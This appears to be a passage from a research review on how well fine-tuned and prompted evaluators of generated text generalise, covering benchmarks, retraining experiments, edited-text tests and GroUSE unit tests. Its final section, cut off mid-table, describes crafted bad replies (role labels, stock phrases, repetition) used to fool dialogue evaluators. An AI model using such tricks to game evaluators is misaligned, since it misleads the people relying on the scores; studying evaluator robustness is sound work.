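| Source | One fact | Averages of about 100 to 1,800 words, by dataset | Averages of 414 to 1,754 tokens, by set |
| Question | Does the reply use the fact? | Do the documents support the claim? | Which response is better? |
| Typical fault | Ignoring the fact, garbled text | An unsupported detail in a fluent sentence | Unsupported claims, wrong refusals, omissions, padding |
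| Writers | People and one early Transformer | Mostly language models and search engines up to 2024 | Mostly language models up to 2024 |

Both newer benchmarks are far better tests of whether an evaluator can detect unsupported claims. An evaluator can't do well on them just by recognising garbled text. It often has to find the relevant sentence in a long document, and in LLM-AggreFact it may also have to combine several sentences.

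Neither benchmark contains ordinary chat replies, though. LLM-AggreFact includes summaries of conversations, but no turns in which a chatbot mixes a fact with an opinion or a joke. HaluEval includes dialogue with deliberately inserted errors, and all four models in Huang and colleagues' comparison did better on this dialogue than on answers or summaries. A developer checking a chatbot would still have to collect some replies and have people label them.

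### What a drop in score can be blamed on

Huang et al. and Xu et al. mostly compare finished models. JudgeLM and Prometheus differ in their training data, backbones, prompts and answer formats, so a low score for one of them can't be traced to a single cause. A few comparisons in the same studies vary fewer factors, and they suggest how much some of these factors can matter.

| What changed | Comparison | Scores |
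|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Prometheus on JudgeLM's test, choosing directly or scoring separately | 24.6, 54.2 |
| Cut-off | SummaC-CV on LLM-AggreFact, fixed or tuned | 62.1, 71.3 |
| Training data | MiniCheck with tuned cut-offs, without or with the new examples | 69.1, 75.1 |
| Backbone | MiniCheck's training data with DeBERTa or Flan-T5, fixed cut-off | 72.6, 74.7 |

With the fixed cut-off, AlignScore trails GPT-4 by 4.9 points on LLM-AggreFact. A badly placed cut-off could account for a gap that size, even if the two models were equally good at checking claims against a document.

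The test sets also differ in difficulty. JudgeLM's score fell 14.2 points, from 82.4% on its own test to 68.2% on PandaLM's, but GPT-4's score fell too. Relative to GPT-4, JudgeLM lost only 5.7 points, going from 1.9 points behind to 7.6. This figure is approximate, because GPT-4 produced the labels for JudgeLM's test and probably had an advantage there.

The most important missing comparison is with the backbone models before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning made the evaluators they tested lose general abilities, but they compare them with GPT-4, which was far stronger to begin with. LLaMA 2 might have done just as badly on HaluEval before it was fine-tuned into Auto-J.

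A drop shows that this product, with this prompt and cut-off, is less accurate on this material. That may be enough for someone choosing an evaluator for refund questions, but a developer can't tell from such a comparison whether to buy more training data or a better backbone.

### When success may come from overlap

High scores on another evaluator's test set are also hard to interpret. JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's test set, but this may reflect similar training material rather than good generalisation. PandaLM's training instructions came from the Alpaca collection, and JudgeLM's sources included Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs the same instructions with new answers.

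MiniCheck's training data may also overlap with its test data, because some of the Wikipedia claims used to create its synthetic documents came from the researchers who built WiCE, one of the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Any overlap evidently gave it no advantage, since MiniCheck scored 75.5% on WiCE without the examples built from Wikipedia claims and 72.2% with them.

Outsiders can't run that check on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, because Bespoke Labs keeps private how it selects training data. The benchmarks also share material, since LLM-AggreFact includes RAGTruth and ContextualJudgeBench takes some of its faithfulness pairs from it. A developer who trains on RAGTruth could therefore improve on both benchmarks, and the two good results would mistakenly look like independent confirmation.

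MiniCheck's training examples and LLM-AggreFact's test examples all concern whether a document supports a claim, so they would share this aspect even if every shared text were removed. MiniCheck's 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact is good evidence that an evaluator can apply a familiar aspect to new sources and new writers, but it doesn't show how the same evaluator would perform on an aspect it wasn't trained on.

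## Experiments that change one thing between training and test

The surest way to find out why an evaluator loses accuracy on new material is to change one part of its training data, retrain it with the same backbone and answer format, and test it again. Comparing released judges can't isolate the cause, because they differ in too many ways at once. Most retraining experiments so far change the texts or the people who rated them, and only a few change the quality aspect.

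### Training BLEURT on bad translations

Text generators improve over time, so an evaluator trained on last year's outputs has to judge better outputs this year. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, simulated this with a single year of data. BLEURT, a fine-tuned version of Google's early language model BERT, scores a sentence by comparing it with a reference sentence. They trained it on 5,344 human-rated translations from the 2017 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

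Sellam and colleagues sorted the translations into ten equal bins, from the worst rated (B = 1) to the best (B = 10). They then kept each translation with a probability that depended on its bin:

- for training, 1/B^α
- for testing, 1/(11 − B)^α

The skew factor α sets how much the training and test sets differ. At α = 0, there is no skew. At α = 3, the worst bin supplies about 84% of the training set and the best bin about 84% of the test set, so the evaluator learns mostly from bad translations and has to rank mostly good ones.

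The experiment varied the skew of the training and test sets separately. Separating them matters because a skewed test set lowered the agreement of every metric, including those not trained on ratings, probably because good translations are close in quality and hard to rank. Any further loss when the test set is held fixed must come from the training data.

The loss was severe for a version of BLEURT fine-tuned directly from BERT. It fell below BERTScore at a training skew of 1.0, and below BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, at 1.5. The researchers first trained the full BLEURT on 6.5 million sentence pairs, which they made by damaging or paraphrasing sentences from Wikipedia. This version fell below the older metrics only at a skew of 3.0.

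However, the sampling also shrinks the training set, to about 1,620 translations at a skew of 1.0, 1,090 at 1.5 and 636 at 3.0. Another experiment by Sellam and colleagues suggests that the size of the training set matters in itself. On a data-to-text dataset with 4,677 rated sentences, the version without the artificial pairs needed about a third of the ratings (some 1,560) to beat the older metrics on most tasks, while a version with them was competitive after 836. Some of the apparent damage from skew may therefore come from having less data. Training on a random 636 translations, good and bad, would have separated the two effects.

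### Biomedical translations

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, changed the subject matter instead. Most fine-tuned translation metrics learn from WMT ratings, which cover material such as news, online shopping and conversation. For the study, linguists with medical experience marked the errors in translated biomedical abstracts, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 translation directions.

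A metric's correlations on the two datasets are not directly comparable, because one set of translations may be easier to rank. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of three metrics that only match words or characters (BLEU, chrF and TER). Nobody tunes these on ratings, so a new domain should affect them little. The table shows the average Kendall correlation for each type of metric.

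| Type of metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character matching | 0.142 | 0.168 | n/a | n/a |
| Uses a language model, no training on ratings | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompted | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The fine-tuned metrics lost almost two thirds of their lead, while metrics such as BERTScore extended theirs. BLEURT, a fine-tuned metric, fell from 0.214 to 0.100. But the prompted metrics also lost their lead, and nobody outside the companies that made the underlying models knows what those models were trained on.

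The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline, because the baselines' performance also changes with the domain. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 on biomedical text, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. As a result, the fine-tuned metrics' lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.01 against BLEU, but only from 0.15 to 0.12 against TER.

Retraining avoids the problem because the test set stays the same. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET, a widely used fine-tuned metric, on its usual WMT data plus some biomedical ratings. COMET's correlation on biomedical text rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 extra ratings, and to 0.328 with 6,000. The WMT data already included about 71,000 ratings of the same kind, so another thousand from the WMT domain would probably have made little difference.

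They also trained COMET's backbone further on biomedical text. This helped BERTScore, which uses the same backbone, but not COMET. At least for COMET on biomedical text, the results clearly favour collecting more labels over improving the backbone.

"Struggle" may also be too strong a word for the title, because WMT ratings did help on biomedical text, though less than biomedical ratings did. A single pass through one set of WMT ratings raised COMET's correlation by 0.21 on both WMT and biomedical text, although these gains are measured from a model with an untrained output layer. The best metric on biomedical text was still a version of COMET, at 0.284, compared with 0.267 for the best metric that used no rating data.

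### New questions for a judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful separation of this kind for judges of language models. The judges receive a question and two responses and must pick the correct one. Questions and responses can each be new, so the study varies them separately.

The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Both have known answers, so no human ratings were needed. Several models answered each question 20 times, and Singh and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. A judge therefore couldn't succeed by recognising which model wrote each response.

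They trained three backbones in three ways, using judgements written by GPT-4o:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the judge learns to reproduce correct judgements, including the explanation.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** the judge sees a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair, and learns to make the correct one relatively more probable.
- **Both together:** the judge learns from the two objectives at once.

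To test the effect of new questions, they wrote two test sets with new responses from the same models. One reuses questions from training and the other has questions the judge has never seen. The question generalisation gap is

gap = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions

A negative gap means the judge does worse on unseen questions. Here is the accuracy on seen and then unseen DeepScaleR questions for judges trained and tested on responses from the stronger models. A judgement counts as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders.

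| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 → 27.8 | 28.7 → 29.1 | 37.7 → 38.0 |
| Supervised | 46.4 → 42.2 | 43.3 → 43.9 | 50.1 → 47.7 |
| DPO | 43.7 → 40.9 | 64.7 → 59.2 | 79.1 → 69.7 |
| Both | 65.2 → 59.3 | 67.3 → 60.9 | 81.3 → 71.1 |

Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 29 of 30 comparisons across both datasets, including those with judges trained on weaker models' responses. Supervised fine-tuning had the smallest drop in accuracy in nine of the ten groups of comparisons that differ only in training method. Singh and colleagues conclude that it "enables the best generalization".

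I think this conclusion is misleading, because the supervised judges mostly started with lower accuracy, which left less room for it to fall. On unseen questions, the supervised Mistral judge was right 47.7% of the time and the DPO judge 69.7%, so the DPO judge is the better choice even though its accuracy fell by nine points.

A fairer measure is the share of the improvement over the untrained backbone that carries over to unseen questions. For the supervised Mistral judge, training added 12.4 points on seen questions and 9.7 on unseen ones, so 78% carried over. For the DPO judge, it added 41.4 and 31.7 points, so 77% carried over. Averaged over all the DeepScaleR judges, the share is 84% for supervised fine-tuning, 80% for DPO and 84% for both together. By this measure, the three methods generalise about equally well.

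The untrained backbones also help check whether the two test sets are equally hard. On MMLU-Pro, supervised judges lost 1.5 points on average, while their backbones, which had trained on neither set, lost 0.8. About half of the judges' small drop therefore seems to come from harder questions.

Part of the remaining advantage on seen questions may come from the judge memorising each question's single right answer during training. Kumar and colleagues' essay-scoring evaluator had a similar advantage when it was trained on the test essays' scores for other rubrics.

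### Stronger and weaker writers

Singh and colleagues also divided the models that wrote the responses into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the DeepScaleR problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The strong group represents models released after the judge's training. The test sets for the two groups use the same questions.

Write A(weak, strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones. Two of the measures Singh and colleagues define are

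- future-proofing = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)
- refresh advantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

On unseen DeepScaleR questions, future-proofing was negative for all nine judges, averaging −3.6 points. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges don't generalise to newer models. But the untrained backbones lost 3.5 points from the same change, so strong models' responses seem harder to judge regardless of training. Zouhar and colleagues tried to solve this problem with their baseline.

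The refresh advantage doesn't have this weakness, because both judges evaluate the same responses. It was positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points, with an average of 4.1. The same judges lost 1.1 points on average on weak responses, so training on up-to-date responses evidently helps with up-to-date responses in particular, and the gain doesn't just reflect strong responses being better training material in general. The benefit on MMLU-Pro was smaller, at 2.7 points.

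A judge trained on weak responses can be trained a little more on strong ones, which takes less compute than starting again. In Singh and colleagues' table of accuracies, this extra training raised the Mistral DPO judge from 65.4% to 66.1% on strong responses to unseen questions, while the judge trained on strong responses from the start reached 69.7%. The Ministral judge did not improve. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the extra training largely removes the advantage of starting again for two of the three backbones.

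In all of these tests, the judge has to find the correct response. The experiments provide a lot of evidence about generalisation to new texts, but no direct evidence about whether a judge of correctness could also judge politeness, for example.

### A judge trained by reinforcement

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about supervised training in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of image judges. They trained two judges from the same backbone on the same six datasets, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the human label, plus a smaller one for following the required format.

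In training, both judges answered yes-or-no questions about one image at a time, such as whether the image was safe. Wu and colleagues then tested them on MJ-Bench, where a judge has to choose the better of two images. The criteria, safety and whether the image matches its description, had also appeared in training. The scores are macro F1, in per cent.

| Training | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Matching a description, single images | Matching a description, pairs |
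|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| Supervised | 89.5 | 49.4 | 82.3 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 60.6 |

The supervised judge was the best of the three at spotting unsafe single images, but no better than guessing when it had to choose between two. The reinforcement judge kept most of its ability when choosing between two. This large difference on safety is a single result. The differences were much smaller on matching images to descriptions, where reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points to the untrained model's score on pairs.

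### Do the two studies conflict?

The two experiments test different shifts. Singh and colleagues kept the format and changed the questions. Wu and colleagues kept the criteria and changed the format, though their images were also new because MJ-Bench is a separate dataset. A judge can handle one of these changes and fail at the other.

The studies also measure success differently. Singh and colleagues' ranking is based on how far a judge falls from its own score on seen questions, while Wu and colleagues compare final scores. If Singh and colleagues' judges are ranked by final scores on unseen questions, supervised fine-tuning comes last on both Mistral-family backbones, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' safety result. (On Llama, DPO comes last.)

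The difference between new questions and a new format does seem to be real. Training still helped on new questions, though less, but it did harm on a new format. Singh and colleagues' supervised judges beat their untrained backbones by 7 to 15 points on unseen DeepScaleR questions, whereas Wu and colleagues' supervised judge scored 24 points below its backbone on pairs of images. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, also did worse than guessing when it had to choose between two.

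Neither study shows that reinforcement learning itself is the remedy. DPO learns from a fixed set of judgements, whereas the method Wu and colleagues used learns from rewards for the model's own attempts. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned before answering, while the supervised judge seems to have learned only the labels, so the reasoning could be what helped. Training a supervised judge on written reasoning would test this, although Huang and colleagues found that training a judge to explain its scores made it less accurate on an unfamiliar safety test. Training on several formats, as Liu and colleagues did for X-Eval, is another, simpler possible remedy.

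### Leaving out one source

When several rated datasets exist for the same aspect, researchers can leave out each in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. *Who Judges the Judge?* does this for a system called Jury-on-Demand. The system uses a pool of ten prompted judges, which it doesn't train. Instead, it trains small models to predict, from features such as a text's length and topic, which judges will agree with people on that text. It then averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reliability. The experiment therefore tests whether the models that select the judges generalise.

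The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings on each source that the selector was not trained on. The static jury is a fixed panel, and the last column gives the correlation for the best of the ten judges on each source.

| Aspect and source left out | Jury-on-Demand | Static jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers, ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers, HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
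| Relevance of answers, MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Groundedness of summaries, DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Groundedness of summaries, SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Groundedness of summaries, TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Groundedness of summaries, UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand came first on six of the seven sources. Its average lead was 0.04 over the static jury but only about 0.01 over the best single judge. The second comparison is a hard test, because nobody could know in advance which judge would be best on a new source.

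The poor result on SummEval may not be due to the missing training data. In another analysis, the same study reports a correlation of 0.576 for the jury on SummEval groundedness, apparently with SummEval included in training. The two figures probably come from different subsets, so they are not a proper comparison, but they don't suggest that leaving SummEval out did any harm. To show whether it did, the table needs another column for a jury trained with the source included and tested on the same texts.

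Leaving a source out of training changes the raters, instructions and systems as well as the texts, so a low score can't show which change caused it.

### Specialising to one test set

The opposite strategy is to give up on generalising. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, point out that developers tend to evaluate each new system on the same few test sets, so an evaluator that works very well on those doesn't need to work anywhere else.

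Their evaluator is a prompted judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which marks the errors in a translation. To judge a new system's translation of a sentence, it first sees how a human rater marked other systems' translations of that same sentence. The score is an F1 computed over characters, so the judge has to mark the right words. These are the averages over two language pairs from WMT 2023:

| Examples in the prompt | F1 |
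|---|---|
| Same sentence, same rater | 51.6 |
| Same sentence, different rater | 34.8 |
| Different sentence, same rater | 27.1 |
| Random mixture from the test set | 34.7 |
| None (XCOMET, a fine-tuned metric) | 33.5 |

The first three rows form a controlled experiment, since the model and the test translations stay the same. Changing the sentence lowers the score by 24.5 points, and changing the rater lowers it by 16.8. Copying explains only part of the benefit. A crude program that marks errors from the examples wherever they reappear in the new translation averages 32.1.

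The approach also needs fairly little data, since the judge already beat XCOMET with rated translations from only three earlier systems. However, a developer needs human ratings for every sentence in the test set, and the judge's advantage disappears on any other sentence.

When its examples came from the rater it was tested against, the judge agreed with that rater far better than a second human did (51.6 against 36.8). It had evidently learned the rater's habits as well as what counts as an error, and Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that their metric specialises to the rater. A high score on this test therefore partly measures imitation, and the same could be true for any evaluator trained and tested on ratings by the same people.

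A developer can also use a few labels from the new material. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied recalibration, which adjusts a judge's scores so that they reflect how likely the judge is to be right. Over 1,176 transfers between domains, the difference in a judge's accuracy between the old and new domains was a poor predictor of whether the old adjustment would still work. An adjustment fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of cases, against 9% for one fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. Sixteen labels can only correct the scale of the scores, not teach a judge to assess a new quality.

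### The same control for aspects

To apply this approach to aspects, a developer would keep the texts the same and change only which aspects have labels. For OpeNLGauge and groundedness, this means training two evaluators from the same backbone on the same dialogues. One gets groundedness labels and the other gets the same number of labels for another aspect, so that the second training set isn't also smaller, as BLEURT's was. Both then score the same new replies for groundedness, in a format both were trained on.

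Let r₀ be the untrained backbone's correlation with the human ratings, r₁ the correlation after training without the aspect, and r₂ the correlation after training with it. The share of the possible improvement that comes from other aspects is

share = (r₁ − r₀)/(r₂ − r₀)

For OpeNLGauge's groundedness test, Kartáč and colleagues report r₀ = 0.374 and r₁ = 0.485, but nobody has measured r₂, so the share is unknown. If r₂ were 0.50, the share would be 0.111/0.126, or 88%, and training on other aspects would have taught the model nearly everything it could learn about groundedness from such labels. If r₂ were 0.65, the share would be 40%.

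The ensemble's 0.704 can't be used in place of r₂, because the ensemble's models are much larger. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be luck, so it would be worth repeating each training run with several random seeds, as Zouhar and colleagues did with COMET. The developer would also have to keep near-synonyms of groundedness out of the training data for r₁.

A developer can also cross new texts with new aspects, just as Singh and colleagues crossed new questions with new writers. There are four cases:

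| | Texts from training | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Aspect from training** | Tests memory | Tests new texts alone |
| **New aspect** | Tests a new aspect, with help from memory | Tests both changes |

Kumar and colleagues' results on essays with held-out rubrics belong in the bottom row. The right-hand column is the more useful comparison for most developers, because it shows how much worse a model does on a new aspect when it can't benefit from having memorised the texts. Filling in that column requires a dataset in which the same people rated every text on every aspect. Topical-Chat and SummEval both qualify, though they are small.

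None of this would show whether a model that fails at a new aspect can't judge it or has misunderstood the definition. Examples in the prompt could help. Gemma 2, one of OpeNLGauge's five labelling models, may have reached a correlation of only 0.332 on groundedness because it looked for unsupported claims. A researcher could show it a few rated replies, including a harmless one that ignores the fact and got a 0. If its correlation then rose towards Llama 3.1 Nemotron's 0.781, the problem was its understanding of the definition. The examples should come from other conversations, because rated replies to the same fact would reveal much more than the definition.

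## Edited texts and unit tests

An evaluator that only recognises good replies can still agree fairly well with human ratings of groundedness. To find out what an evaluator is judging, researchers can damage one aspect of a text and have the evaluator score the original and the damaged version on several aspects. The score for the damaged aspect should fall and the other scores should stay the same.

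### Three versions of one reply

Suppose the system again receives the fact "An octopus has three hearts" and replies "Lucky you! An octopus has three hearts." One edit changes only the fact, giving "Lucky you! An octopus has two hearts." Another damages only the grammar, giving "Lucky you! An octopus have three heart." Here are the scores out of 5 that three imaginary evaluators might give, where groundedness means that the supplied fact supports the reply.

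| Evaluator judges | Groundedness: original | Wrong fact | Bad grammar | Fluency: original | Wrong fact | Bad grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each aspect separately | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Overall quality | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the writing | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Only the top row shows an evaluator judging groundedness. Its score falls for the wrong fact but not for bad grammar, while the groundedness score from the evaluator of overall quality falls for both. A lower score for the wrong fact is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator is judging groundedness.

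Even the top row has another possible explanation. The backbone may have learned in training that octopuses have three hearts, and reject "two" without using the supplied fact. To check this, a researcher can change the supplied fact to "An octopus has two hearts" without changing the replies. If the evaluator uses the supplied fact, the groundedness scores for "three hearts" and "two hearts" should swap.

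These edits don't suit the Topical-Chat question of whether a reply uses the fact, since people could disagree about the reply with two hearts. A better edit for that question would remove the fact, leaving "Lucky you! I love octopuses."

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for tests of this kind:

- invariance S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter
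- sensitivity R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should matter

A judge that gives every text the same score has S = 1 and R = 0, so high invariance is weak evidence of a good judge unless sensitivity is also reported.

### Eighteen edits to a thousand texts

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus with edits like these. The researchers read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common aspects in a tree, in which grammaticality, for example, is part of fluency. They designed 18 edits, each meant to harm one aspect and the broader aspects above it. They used GPT-4 with handwritten examples to make 14 of them and simple rules to make the other four. They applied all 18 to 1,000 short texts, including summaries and paraphrases.

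One summary is about Josh, who wants a tablet, and Brian, who thinks other brands are better than Apple. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell on average over all the texts.

| Edit | Example | Grammaticality | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | "Josh wantts" | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Use wrong verb forms | "Josh want to buying" | 2.97 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
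| Reorder sentences | The last sentence comes first | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Add unsupported details | Brian reviews gadgets | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Contradict the source | Brian says Apple is best | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.49 |
| Negate a statement | Josh will not call Brian | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores fell by 2.78 points when a text contradicted its source, although the definition instructed it to judge grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". Its faithfulness scores fell by 3.49 points for contradictions but only 0.69 for misspellings. Contradictions therefore affected its grammaticality scores much more than misspellings affected its faithfulness scores, which is less harmful for measuring groundedness than the reverse would be.

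GPT-3.5 also missed much of the damage. Reordering sentences barely changed the coherence score it gave, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11. Negating a statement, which reverses its meaning, lowered the faithfulness score by less than half a point.

GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage than GPT-3.5, but it also lowered the unrelated scores more. Prometheus did worst on both counts and barely distinguished the aspects. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably. The same pattern appeared when the prompt contained no criterion, so the researchers suspect that models check grammar and contradictions regardless of the prompt.

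*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this confusion as a problem of discriminant validity, another name for divergent validity. Edits test discriminant validity more directly than correlations between aspects do, because the researcher knows what changed in the text.

### Themis on edited texts and new tasks

Some of the same researchers then tried to reduce the confusion through training. They favoured training examples for *Themis* whose explanations, according to GPT-4, kept to the aspect being evaluated. They later tested Themis with edits aimed at fluency, coherence, informativeness and consistency, and measured how far its scores fell on the aspects each edit should not have affected. The average fall was 0.79 for Themis, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.27 for Prometheus.

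Themis did best, but its ratings still fell by most of a point when they should not have changed. The comparison also measures only invariance, so an evaluator that gave every text a 5 would have scored a perfect zero and beaten all three models.

The researchers also tested Themis on two tasks absent from its training, instruction following and long-form question answering, with five quality aspects for each. They measured its performance by the average Spearman correlation with human ratings.

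| Evaluator | Instruction following | Long answers | All ten aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 0.466 | 0.624 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.442 |
| Auto-J | 0.498 | 0.137 | 0.317 |

Nearly all of Themis's lead over GPT-4 came from long answers. On instruction following, it was about level with GPT-4 and slightly behind Auto-J, which is less surprising because Auto-J's developers built it to judge answers to general instructions. (The paper's text assigns the two sets of aspects to the opposite tasks from its results table. The table is probably right, since one set includes "simple language" and "example usage", which suit long explanations.)

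The tasks were new, but some of the aspects had appeared in Themis's training corpus. That corpus includes story ratings from the same paper as these test ratings, and the story ratings cover aspects such as clarity and relevance. The results also don't include a score for Llama 3 8B before training, so they don't show how much of the 0.545 came from the backbone.

Groundedness was probably not a held-out aspect for Themis either. Although its developers kept Topical-Chat out of the training data, they included Mehri and Eskenazi's PersonaChat ratings, where raters judged how well a reply uses its fact. Themis beat OpeNLGauge on Topical-Chat groundedness, but unlike OpeNLGauge, it had very likely learned to rate this aspect during training.

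### GroUSE's sixteen cases

With an edited text, a researcher knows whether the score should rise or fall. A unit test also specifies the correct score. The term comes from software, where a unit test runs one small part of a program and compares the result with a known correct one.

GroUSE, by Muller and colleagues, contains 144 unit tests for evaluators of answers based on documents. It has nine questions with 16 cases each, and the documents and the answer change slightly from case to case. The evaluator scores relevancy and completeness from 1 to 5. It gives yes/no scores for faithfulness, for the usefulness of any extra information after a refusal, and for whether the system was right to answer or refuse. The evaluator must leave blank any score that doesn't apply, such as relevancy for a plain refusal.

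| Case | Documents contain | The answer | Correct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer | Gives it correctly | Full marks |
| 2 | Only related facts | Says there is no answer | Full marks |
| 3 | Only related facts | Says so and adds related facts | Full marks |
| 4 | The answer, in great detail | Gives the key points briefly | Full marks |
| 5 | Nothing relevant | Says there is no answer | Full marks |
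| 6 | An absurd answer | Repeats it | Full marks |
| 7 | Only absurd related facts | Says there is no answer and repeats them | Full marks |
| 8 | The answer | Gives it, with irrelevant material | Relevancy below 5 |
| 9 | Nothing relevant | Offers irrelevant material as an answer | Relevancy 1, should have refused |
| 10 | The answer | Leaves part of it out | Completeness below 5 |
| 11 | The answer | Says there is no answer | Completeness 1, should have answered |
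| 12 | The answer | Says there is none but adds related facts | Completeness 1, should have answered |
| 13 | Nothing relevant | Says so and adds off-topic facts | Not useful |
| 14 | The answer | Cites the wrong document | Not faithful |
| 15 | The answer | Omits a citation | Not faithful |
| 16 | The answer | Distorts a fact | Not faithful |

Case 16 is the most similar to the reply that says an octopus has two hearts. Its relevancy and completeness scores must stay at 5, so an evaluator that lowers every score because of a wrong fact also fails. But case 16 accounts for only nine of the 144 tests, and the other faithfulness faults concern citations.

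RAGAS, a popular toolkit for evaluating such answers, shows how one aspect can affect the score for another. It gave an answer about Pluto and Neptune 0.75 for faithfulness, while human annotators gave it 1. Everything in the answer was faithful, but some of it was irrelevant to the question.

### Agreement with GPT-4 and passing the tests

Muller and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate about 1,200 answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 of the evaluations and kept the other 200 to measure how well it agreed with GPT-4. Its pass rate on GroUSE rose from 39.9% to 81.4%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 and 96.2% for people. (The paper's text gives 83%, but the results by score average 81.4%.)

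The starting figure is low partly because Llama had to return all the scores at once. The same untrained model passed 69.3% when given separate prompts. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to handle one long prompt.

The table shows agreement with GPT-4 on the 200 answers alongside the pass rate on GroUSE. Agreement is a Spearman correlation for completeness and a macro F1 for faithfulness.

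| Evaluator | Completeness: agreement | Tests passed | Faithfulness: agreement | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 81.9% | 0.57 | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, one prompt | 0.23 | 18.1% | 0.47 | 56.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, separate prompts | 0.71 | 49.3% | 0.72 | 59.7% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.51 | 41.7% | 0.55 | 38.2% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.62 | 25.0% | 0.75 | 72.2% |
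| GPT-4 | n/a | 88.9% | n/a | 92.4% |

On completeness, the fine-tuned model agreed with GPT-4 less than the untrained model with separate prompts did, but passed far more tests. The larger Prometheus 2 also agreed with GPT-4 more than the fine-tuned model did, but passed only a quarter of the tests.

Because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, an evaluator that scores every answer's completeness one point too low can still correlate perfectly with GPT-4. But if it never gives a 5, it fails the seven of 16 tests where 5 is the correct score. Muller and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their fine-tuned model's relevancy scores. These matched GPT-4's well on very good and very bad answers, which most of the tests contain, but less well on answers in between.

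The two measures also use different answers. The 200 answers used to measure agreement were generated from ordinary questions, while GroUSE concentrates on edge cases and subtle errors, so even an evaluator with a perfectly calibrated scale could do well on one set and badly on the other. The pass rate is more useful for blocking unsupported answers.

Faithfulness is the score closest to groundedness, and it is the only one on which fine-tuning lowered the pass rate, from 56.9% to 52.8%. Both rates are below the 62.5% that an evaluator would reach by calling every answer faithful, since 10 of the 16 cases contain faithful information. This failure is not visible in the overall rate of 81.4%.

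### Adversarial replies in dialogue

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested dialogue evaluators with replies designed to fool them. They took 60 conversations from Topical-Chat and 100 from DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations with no supplied facts. In each conversation, they altered the original reply or replaced it with a bad one. The bad replies included ones that began with a label such as "teacher:", stock phrases like "I don't know", replies with scrambled grammar, and replies that repeated the previous turn or the supplied fact.

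An attack succeeds when the evaluator fails to rank the original reply above the bad one. The table gives the success rate for attacks based on repetition, beside the Kendall correlation with human ratings of overall quality.

| Evaluator | DailyDialog: correlation | Attacks that succeed | Topical-Chat: correlation | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
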